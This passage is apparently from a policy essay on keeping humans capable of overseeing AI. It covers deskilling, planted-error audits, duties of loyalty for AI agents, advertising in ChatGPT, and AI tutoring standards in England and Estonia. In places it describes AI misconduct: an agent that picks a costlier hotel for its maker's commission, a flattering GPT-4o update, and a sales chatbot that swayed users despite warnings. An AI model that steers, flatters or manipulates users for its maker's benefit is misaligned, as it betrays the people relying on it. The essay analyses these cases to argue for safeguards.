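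All these rules rely on someone who can tell when the AI is wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, doubt that such people will always be available. A radiographer can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows the image will be blurred. A pilot has warning lights and has memorised what to do when they come on. AI systems seldom give such signals, and a wrong answer can look like a right one, so overseers have few cues for when to stop and think.

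The second part of the objection is that overseers may lose their skills. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who said they knew less about their customers and procedures as they relied more on AI. They also cite auditors who, after working mainly with support software, were less able to do audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience. The first finding rests on self-reports, and the auditors' employers may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is real, a law could make an official responsible for catching errors while the system she supervises makes her worse at catching them. She would then take the blame for failures she had little chance of preventing.

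Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the AI Act includes requirements meant to ensure that overseers can do the job. Article 26, which the omnibus has also delayed, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that such people can understand and stop. On this view, if an official cannot do the job, that is evidence that her employer or the provider has broken the law, and they should be blamed.

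Buijsman and colleagues also want to keep oversight. They propose systems that warn users when a failure is likely, a more careful division of work between people and AI, training that protects skills, and friction at suitable points. They accept that some losses of skill do not matter. A programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with AI may have made a good trade, whereas a judge who can no longer assess a parole case without software has lost an ability that her office depends on.

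The experiments on confidence scores and friction showed that some of these remedies are still weak, so a legal duty to provide them would not guarantee effective oversight. Authorities could instead require deployers to occasionally plant known errors among real cases and report how many their staff catch. An office whose officials caught 9 in 10 would have good evidence that its oversight works. If they caught 2 in 10, the office would have to give them more time, retrain them or stop counting their signatures as a safeguard.

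## Business: workplace rules and duties of loyalty

An employer can plant errors to test reviewers, retrain staff or give reviewers more time without a law requiring it, and it has good reason to because it pays for the mistakes its employees approve. A company that offers an assistant to the public may have the opposite incentive, since it can sometimes earn more from advice that is worse for the user. Keeping people alert and their skills in use does not remove that incentive.

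### Keeping employees in practice

Many of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for organisations concern fatigue. Employees who supervise agents would take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks, share long or risky jobs in shifts, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. They would also regularly do their own work without AI to preserve their skills. The company would choose reviewers who know the work, stop people from approving output they benefit from, and drop targets that reward volume over scrutiny.

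Employers could also look for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. A reviewer who missed a planted error might get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data in performance evaluations, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target.

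An employer also learns little about one person from a few planted errors. An employee who catches 6 out of 10 could plausibly have a true detection rate between 26% and 88%. If a team catches 60 out of 100, the plausible range is about 50% to 70%. Planted errors are therefore better for checking whether a team's oversight works than for ranking its members.

Training people to notice fatigue looks like the weakest of these measures, because a tired reviewer has to judge her own tiredness. In the experiment on silent defects, programmers were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Breaks and rotations don't require a reviewer to notice that she is tired. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so shorter sessions might help, but that experiment did not test whether a break restores attention.

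### The example of aviation

Airlines have worried about lost skills for much longer. In *Human Agency in the Age of AI*, Jordan (2026) describes the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. Jordan blames a loss of manual skill and notes that pilots on long flights may fly by hand for less than ten minutes. The industry responded by tightening its requirements for manual-flight training.

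One accident cannot show how much the loss of skill mattered. The pilots also had contradictory airspeed readings, which could confuse even someone who flies by hand every day. Practising manual flight in good conditions would not teach pilots to recognise such a failure, so they need to practise failures too. Similarly, a lawyer who drafts some contracts without AI keeps up her drafting skills, but she also needs practice at finding the kinds of mistakes an agent makes.

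Jordan wants other professions to follow aviation's example under a "Pilot-Hours Principle". To renew their certification, doctors would have to show they can diagnose without AI, and bar examinations would test legal reasoning that candidates can't delegate. In the most dangerous fields, such as nuclear command, organisations would hold regular drills with the AI switched off.

The United States Navy has already adopted a similar rule for GPS. It found that officers were losing the ability to navigate by the stars, and naval academies brought back celestial navigation training in 2015. Jordan gives no figures on whether this training, or the stricter flight training, made people better at handling failures. There is even less evidence for AI at work. Riva and colleagues call their suggestions for organisations "proposals to be validated rather than established practice". They ask whether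 a company's teams would perform as well if their assistant stopped working for a week. A company could find out by switching it off for a few randomly chosen teams.

Unaided practice reduces output less than one might expect. Working without AI one day in ten lowers an employee's total output by 5% if AI doubles her daily output, and by 8% if AI multiplies it by five. That loss is reasonable where an undetected error could be very expensive, but wasteful where the skill no longer matters.

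Employees might not choose to make this sacrifice, especially if their pay depends on output. Riva and colleagues cite a formal model in which accurate AI advice makes people put so much less effort into learning that the general knowledge they all rely on declines. They stress that this is a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in a real organisation. Companies face a similar temptation, because one that sets aside time for practice bears a cost its competitors can avoid. Aviation's training requirements avoid this problem because they apply to competing airlines alike.

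### A duty of loyalty

When Marta uses her own agent, no employer protects her. She relies on the agent's maker much as a client relies on a lawyer, who has knowledge the client lacks and could exploit that advantage. The law calls the lawyer a fiduciary, meaning that the lawyer must act in the client's interests and not profit at the client's expense.

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin applied this idea to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He pointed out that doctors, lawyers and accountants must not use what clients tell them against those clients. Online services also hold sensitive information, but they have no such duty unless they promise it, and they can reserve the right to change their terms. Balkin proposed treating some of these services as "information fiduciaries", with duties that depend on the service and on how much people must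 trust it. His essay *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, which would also bind anyone with whom a company shares the data.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, extend the argument from handling information to taking action. The law of agency forbids someone who acts for another person from secretly profiting from that position. If you send someone to buy goods for $10,000 and she finds them for $9,000, she may not keep the difference. Riedl and Desai distinguish errors, such as a shopping bot exceeding its user's wishes by paying $31.43 for a dozen eggs, from disloyalty, such as a bot choosing expensive eggs because its maker has a deal with the shop. They argue that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless does not ensure that it puts the user's interests before its maker's.

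Software cannot pay damages, so a duty of loyalty would have to fall on companies. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) would apply it to whoever controls an assistant that people come to rely on over time, because the company invites that reliance by designing the assistant to present itself as acting for the user. The duty could cover companion chatbots as well as a general assistant that someone has used for months and given personal information. Lange argues that a company could not escape the duty by denying it in the terms of service. But some legal scholars regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, which a company might be able to exclude.

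### A hotel booking with a commission

Suppose Marta asks her agent to book three nights in Lisbon for at most €500. It finds two equally good hotels. One costs €425 and pays the agent's maker nothing, while the other costs €450 and pays a commission of €45. Suppose the agent chooses the hotel with the lower value of

price − w × commission

where w is the weight it gives to a euro for its maker compared with a euro for Marta. The first hotel scores 425 and the second 450 − 45w, so the agent chooses the more expensive hotel if w is above 25/45, or about 0.56. Marta sees a booking within her budget and may never learn that she could have saved €25.

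A loyal agent would set w to zero. The proposals differ on what else its maker must do. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) lets a company disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse the service. Lange's stricter proposal requires the company to eliminate the conflict if it can, otherwise to keep it from affecting the agent's judgment, and to stop the activity if it can do neither.

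The maker could remove the conflict by passing the commission on to Marta. The second hotel would then cost her €405, and the agent would be right to choose it. Or the maker could keep the commission but hide it from the part of the system that ranks hotels. If every hotel paid the same fee, the maker would no longer have a reason to prefer one over another, but it would still earn nothing if the agent suggested that Marta stay with her sister.

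In Lange's view, the maker can breach its duty even if Marta loses nothing. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client was entitled to a decision made without that conflict of interest. The EU's ban on manipulation, by contrast, requires significant harm, and €25 would hardly qualify. A duty of loyalty would therefore cover many small betrayals that the ban misses, although consumer law may already cover some of them.

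### Loyalty without a commission

A company can also have a conflict of interest even when nobody pays it to recommend anything. Lange separates three kinds of data that developers use to improve assistants. Measures of real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those measures, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings mislead and leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce use. Measures of how long people stay or how much they spend create a direct conflict.

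By this standard, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty, since the company withdrew it within days. Keeping it because it increased ChatGPT use would have been disloyal. An outsider who saw only the model's replies could not tell carelessness from disloyalty, so Lange wants companies to record the reasons for such decisions. Lange also recommends separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats its users.

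The duty is harder to define when a person's interests are less clear than the price of a hotel. If Marta asks whether to leave her partner, she and the company may disagree about what is good for her, and the company could use its duty as an excuse to impose its own view. Erickson answers that a loyal assistant should advise without acting as a moral authority. It might warn someone who asks about vaping and still answer the question. Lange's duty of care raises a different problem. It requires companies to look for harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence, so they must observe their users more closely. Lange accepts that this gives companies more power over users.

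### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has promised one part of what a duty of loyalty would require. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). They appear to adults on the Free and Go plans, but not on the more expensive ones. OpenAI says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels them and displays them separately. It matches them to the subject of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the conversations. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics, and users can turn off personalisation.

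By 21 October, ChatGPT advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In March, OpenAI had reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT is loyal to its users, because they may not notice bias. Most people who wrote with biased autocomplete thought its suggestions were balanced.

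If OpenAI keeps its promise, a hotel's payment will not change ChatGPT's answer to Marta, but other conflicts of interest will remain. OpenAI can show more advertisements when people use ChatGPT more, so it has a reason to prolong conversations. It also selects advertisements using what people have told ChatGPT. This may be harmless when someone looking up recipes sees an offer for groceries. It would be more troubling if someone who had confided about her debts saw an offer for an expensive loan, since Balkin's duty would forbid using her information against her.

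OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September of "Sponsored Agents" that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The agent represents the business that pays for it, as a salesperson does. People may still trust it as they trust ChatGPT, because it appears in the same place. In the bookshop experiment, labels and a warning barely reduced the influence of a chatbot told to sell.

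Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse is closer to the hotel example, because the company's income would depend on what the agent gets people to buy.

### Duties to users and to shareholders

The best-known objection to information fiduciaries is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main example is Facebook. The directors of such a company already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Their summary in *Symposium* adds that the company has little reason to put users first as long as only advertisers pay. They fear that calling such a company a fiduciary would make it look trustworthy and weaken support for reforms aimed at its business model and market power.

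Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the conflict between legal duties is an illusion. Under Delaware law, directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply, and they could be liable to shareholders if they deliberately broke it for profit. Financial companies already owe similar duties to clients, and Tuch reports that courts dealing with those companies have not identified the problem Khan and Pozen describe. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* goes further and argues that Delaware law already contains a duty of this kind.

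Tuch's reply is convincing about what directors may do but less so about what companies will do, because a company that depends on advertisers will still want to interpret its duties to users narrowly. Tuch answers that self-interest is why fiduciary duties are useful, but leaves open how much the duties would disrupt the companies' business models. Balkin expects the duties to transform those models and also wants stronger competition law.

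Some of the objections apply less to AI assistants than to Facebook. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook gives people access to a network, whereas doctors and lawyers offer individual judgment. An assistant that tells Marta which contract to sign is much closer to a lawyer. If she pays for a subscription, its maker also has some reason to please her, though the maker may earn more by taking commissions as well. Khan and Pozen's objection about consent remains strong, since people cannot agree to a conflict of interest they don't know about.

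### Disclosure, audits and liability

A duty of loyalty is one of several ways to give people good reason to trust an assistant. The hotel booking shows how these ways differ.

| Measure | Effect on the hotel booking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Marta learns about the €45 commission | She may still not hear about the cheaper hotel |
| Outside audit | An auditor changes only the commission and sees whether the agent's choice changes | The auditor needs access and must repeat the test after updates |
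| Liability | Marta can recover her €25 | She must discover the loss and think it worth a claim |
| Duty of loyalty | The commission may not affect the choice | Somebody has to prove that it did |

Disclosure is the easiest measure to introduce and probably the least effective by itself. Erickson hopes that open disclosure would strengthen trust in the long run, but the bookshop experiment suggests that disclosure would not protect people from a persuasive agent.

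Audits can detect bias that users cannot see. Jordan compares AI companies with drug makers, whose products people trust because independent reviewers have examined them, not because the executives have good values. Balkin wants regulators to be able to inspect companies' algorithms. Under Lange's proposal for the duty of care, reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer would have access to its training data and monitoring systems, and the right to publish what they find. But audits do little to stop bias unless a rule forbids it.

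Liability gives companies a reason to follow such a rule. Few travellers would sue over €25, but if an agent overcharged a million of them by that amount, the total of €25 million would be enough to justify action by a regulator or a group of customers. A duty of loyalty would make their case easier to prove, because they would have to show that the commission influenced the agent, not that each traveller suffered serious harm.

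This combination suits bookings and purchases, where an auditor can change one payment and compare the results. Advice about a career or a relationship seldom has a price to compare, so an auditor could instead ask the developer to train two versions of an assistant, one rewarded for keeping users and one not, and see which more often encourages people to end the conversation and talk to a friend.

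## Education: standards for schools and universities

An assistant loyal to Marta will write her the best complaint it can, because she wants her money back. Suppose her twelve-year-old daughter, Lena, has to write a letter of complaint for homework. Her teacher set the task so that she would learn to organize an argument, and a chatbot that writes the letter for her defeats that purpose. An employer can sensibly accept some loss of unaided performance in exchange for better finished work, but a school usually can't, because unaided performance is what it is trying to improve.

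Lena has not yet learned the skill that her mother, Marta, might slowly lose, so she cannot tell whether a chatbot's draft is any good. The Estonian researcher Tammets told Research in Estonia (2025) that students need a solid foundation before they can develop higher-order thinking. She warned that students without strong thinking skills may just copy an AI's answers instead of evaluating them.

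### England's standards for AI products

The English Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), mainly for developers and suppliers, sets out what AI products should do to count as safe for schools and colleges. An update on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development and manipulation.

Suppose Lena's school buys an AI writing tutor. By default, the tutor should ask Lena to attempt a first step or explain what she already understands, rather than give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should then offer a hint and gradually add detail, showing a full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt. If the product also has a writing aid that produces finished text more readily, it should make switching to that aid somewhat harder or require her teacher's approval. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as when pupils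 are reviewing what they have already learned.

The tutor should also detect cognitive offloading and report to teachers how often pupils request it and how much the tutor allows. The signs include clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of an answer. Developers should have experts monitor how the product affects pupils' development and should publish a plan that names the outcomes they will measure.

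The Turkish school trial, which compared a hint-giving chatbot with an ordinary one, gives some support to the rule about hints. But software may fail to recognise a genuine attempt, since a student can type any sentence to unlock the answer. Counting pasted text as offloading would wrongly flag a paragraph the student drafted in another program and miss an answer copied by hand from a phone.

The rule against worked examples may also go too far. Teachers often show beginners how to solve one problem before asking them to try the next, and the two top scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial also began with finished code. Both are reasons to test the rule before enforcing it strictly.

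The section on manipulation applies to tools for both teachers and pupils. Products should not flatter or deceive users, express unjustified confidence, or motivate them through guilt, fear or pressure to conform. They should not prolong use to increase revenue, steer people towards paid options or mix advertising into teaching. Unlike the EU's ban, these rules apply even without significant harm, so a tutor that calls each of Lena's paragraphs brilliant would break them even if the praise did her no harm.

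Tim Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the new standards. Davies works at Connected by Data, which ran student discussions that helped shape the update. In November, ministers gave more detail about a government-run certification scheme for educational technology. Participation may become a legal requirement if too few companies join, according to Lucas (2026) in *Ed tech certification scheme*. Certification will focus on whether products meet safety requirements, so a certificate could assure a school that an AI tutor withholds answers, but not that pupils learn more with it.

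### Estonia's AI Leap and England's caution

Estonia has gone further and given its students AI. According to Eurydice, a European network that reports on education systems, the AI Leap programme began with support from the president's Digital Advisory Board, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise. The state and the private sector each pay half the cost. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* puts the first year's participants at about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers. The programme also aims to prevent "lazy AI use", Euronews (2026) reports, and teachers meet once or twice a month to develop new ways of teaching.

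Most of these students were already familiar with AI. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites a study from early 2024 in which 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of the teachers in that study had never used it in their work. Teachers seem to have caught up since then. In spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in the programme used AI at work.

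Students have been slower to take up the programme's own app, which became available to all 20,000 of them in late January 2026. Apolitical reports that by March, 7,700 had activated an account and just under half of those used it each week. Weekly users were therefore fewer than one in five students, and the rest may well have kept using ordinary chatbots. Those who tested the app before its release liked being asked questions instead of being given answers.

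Schools also differ widely. A participant in the programme visited five of them and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. In some schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password (Õpetajate Leht, *Tehisaru*, 2026). The programme held discussions with 950 students, who most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates (Õpetajate Leht, *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid*, 2026).

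These figures cover take-up and opinions. Apolitical reports that learning outcomes are not yet known and that results from a trial are due later in 2026. AI Leap began planning with vocational schools in the spring, before it had those results.

England has been more restrictive, although it has no general ban. In November 2026, a minister, Paul Waugh, said when asked about potential harm that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the department's standards, which cover tutoring chatbots. It came five months after the government chose six companies to develop AI tutoring tools for schools, as Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports.

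The approved tools in the two countries may end up very similar, since Estonia's app already asks students questions and England wants tutors to do the same. The governments' roles differ more. Estonia distributes the tool and trains teachers to use it, while England sets expectations for suppliers. England also lacks results. In June 2026, its main education research body opened a £2.5 million fund to fill an "urgent evidence gap", including whether pupils now offload their thinking (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*).

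### Who stays in control of learning

In June 2025, researchers met in Germany to discuss human agency in education, defining agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices and influence events. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports four ways of protecting it. People can oversee AI, use it to complement their own abilities, or learn when to trust or override it. The fourth way is to design the whole setting, including the roles of parents, classmates and schools, around people's aims.

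These aims can conflict. A record of every request Lena makes would help her teacher supervise her, but it might also make her afraid to ask a foolish question. The workshop's participants warned that excessive monitoring can reduce agency. The English standards run this risk because they call for products to report each pupil's time on the system and level of personal engagement, but not the content of personal messages.

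The participants also debated whether developers should build limits into AI to protect agency. Limits could stop an AI tutor from taking over, but someone has to choose them, and rigid ones might make education more uniform. The participants favoured both making AI explainable and teaching people to cope with systems they can't fully understand. They suggested restricting AI's role at first and widening it as learners gain skill and confidence.

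The report summarises a discussion and contains no new data on learning. In one study it cites, researchers gave teachers more control over AI-based training, and those who were already motivated to improve benefited most. If pupils respond similarly, policies that let them choose how to use AI will mainly help the most motivated.

### A chatbot as a thinking partner

In spring 2025, an applied statistics course at an American university tried to build good habits into its assignments. Students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, then reported what had changed in their thinking. They handed in their chat logs, and about five points on each assignment depended on how well they had used the chatbot. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 14 students.

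By the end, students felt more confident about statistics. Their average confidence rating for choosing the right statistical test, for example, rose from 1.57 to 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 3. They also rated their knowledge of AI higher on eight of nine measures, or seven after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not reliably change.

The course had no comparison group, so it cannot show that ChatGPT helped. Students should feel more confident about statistics after taking a statistics course, with or without ChatGPT. The ratings were also self-reported, and many students chose the top rating at the end, which made it hard to distinguish between them. The critical thinking test did not rely on self-reports, but with only 14 students it could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

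In the chat logs, students most often pasted in a finished answer and asked whether it was correct. A few had ChatGPT answer the reflection questions for them, and a few used it to pursue ideas of their own, such as how someone might misinterpret a confidence interval. Only about one message in nine involved what the researchers call higher-order thinking, though a language model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human coders on just 82% of a sample.

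Using a chatbot to check a finished answer is reasonable, and much better for learning than copying, but it is not the partnership the course was meant to create. Zahra and colleagues expect students to stop using the chatbot merely to confirm answers once they earn marks for the quality of their questions. Their pilot casts doubt on this, because it already gave marks for using ChatGPT well. They also noticed that ChatGPT often ended its replies with a question like "Does that make sense?", to which students said yes and moved on. The researchers are considering having it ask open questions instead, which might keep the discussion going.

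### Four policies and what happens at home

A school can control what pupils do in supervised lessons but has much less control over their homework, so each of the main policies depends on an assumption about what they do outside class.

| Policy | Assumption about pupils outside class | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | They will not use it for homework either | 90% of Estonian upper-secondary students had used AI for learning before AI Leap began |
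| Allow unrestricted use | They will ask for explanations and keep working as long as before | Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam, but supervised American students learned more with AI |
| Provide tutors that withhold answers | They will not switch to an ordinary chatbot | Turkish students whose chatbot gave hints did about as well as those without AI |
| Assess pupils without AI | They will practise properly because a test is coming | The American students knew they would be tested, but Chinese students who rushed homework with AI did worse in exams |

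The case for unrestricted use is weakest for homework, where no supervisor or fixed session keeps pupils working. Heavier users in the survey of STEM students reported less reflection, which is consistent with this concern but does not prove it.

A ban and a tutor that withholds answers look equally good in the Turkish trial, so the choice between them may depend on which policy leaves fewer pupils copying from an ordinary chatbot at home. If 40% of a class did this and lost as much as the Turkish students did, the class's average exam score would fall by almost 7% (0.4 × 17%), whatever the official policy. A good tutor could reduce the share of pupils who copy if they like using it, but Estonia's early figures suggest that many will not use it regularly.

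A school can assess pupils' unaided work without knowing what happens at home, and doing so takes away much of the reward for copying. When unsupervised coursework counts towards a grade, pupils can gain marks by handing it to AI. Whittaker (2026), in *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves*, warns that they risk trading a short-term grade for a longer-term gap. An end-of-year exam reveals the gap too late to do much about it, but short unaided tests every few weeks would show Lena and her teacher sooner whether her practice is working.

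Exams also test some abilities better than others. Nobody can complete a long research project in two hours, so a university that relied only on exams might stop teaching students to do one. It could instead keep assigning projects and ask each student to explain and defend their work in person. Collecting chat logs, as the statistics course did, is less secure, since a student can hand in one conversation and withhold another.

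The trial evidence favours combining unaided assessment with AI tutors that give hints, but no experiment has tested that combination over a school year. Researchers could randomly assign schools either to provide such a tutor or to ban AI. They could give pupils in both groups the same unaided tests and survey them anonymously about their AI use at home.

### Access now or later

The best argument for giving pupils access to AI tutors is that some have no one else to help them. If a child's family cannot afford a private tutor and the parents cannot explain the schoolwork, the alternative may be no help at all, so the AI does not have to match a good human tutor to be worthwhile. The English government hopes its AI tutoring programme will help disadvantaged pupils. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors have asked the government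 to consult them before introducing the tools, because they fear the tools will lack human oversight.

The average gain across the studies that Contractor and Reyes collected is encouraging, but a tutor that gave hints did not improve the Turkish students' exam scores. Access to AI could even widen the gap between pupils if those with attentive parents use it for explanations while others use it to finish their work quickly.

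One reason for delay is that little is known about AI's long-term effects on children. In October 2026, Ian Bauckham, head of the English exams regulator Ofqual, warned against "undiscriminating" use of AI and pointed to the harm he believes unlimited access to smartphones has done (Tes, *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools*, 2026). The comparison with phones is a reason for caution but not evidence about AI. A more direct reason for delay is that some losses would be hard to make up. A child who never becomes fluent in reading will struggle in most other subjects, whereas a teenager can learn to use a chatbot fairly quickly.

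Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, since a pupil who is falling behind in mathematics this year will not get the year back. Nor does keeping AI out of school stop children from using it elsewhere. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, says that pupils below upper-secondary level already use AI on a massive scale. The main trials tested secondary-school students, university students and adults, so they are a poor guide to how AI would affect an eight-year-old learning to write.

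Schools can allow different uses of AI at different stages instead of setting one starting age for all of them. Lena's teacher could have her write several letters alone, then let her ask a chatbot to criticise her drafts, and let it draft for her only once she can reliably find the faults in what it writes. An occasional letter written in class without AI would show whether she could still write one herself.
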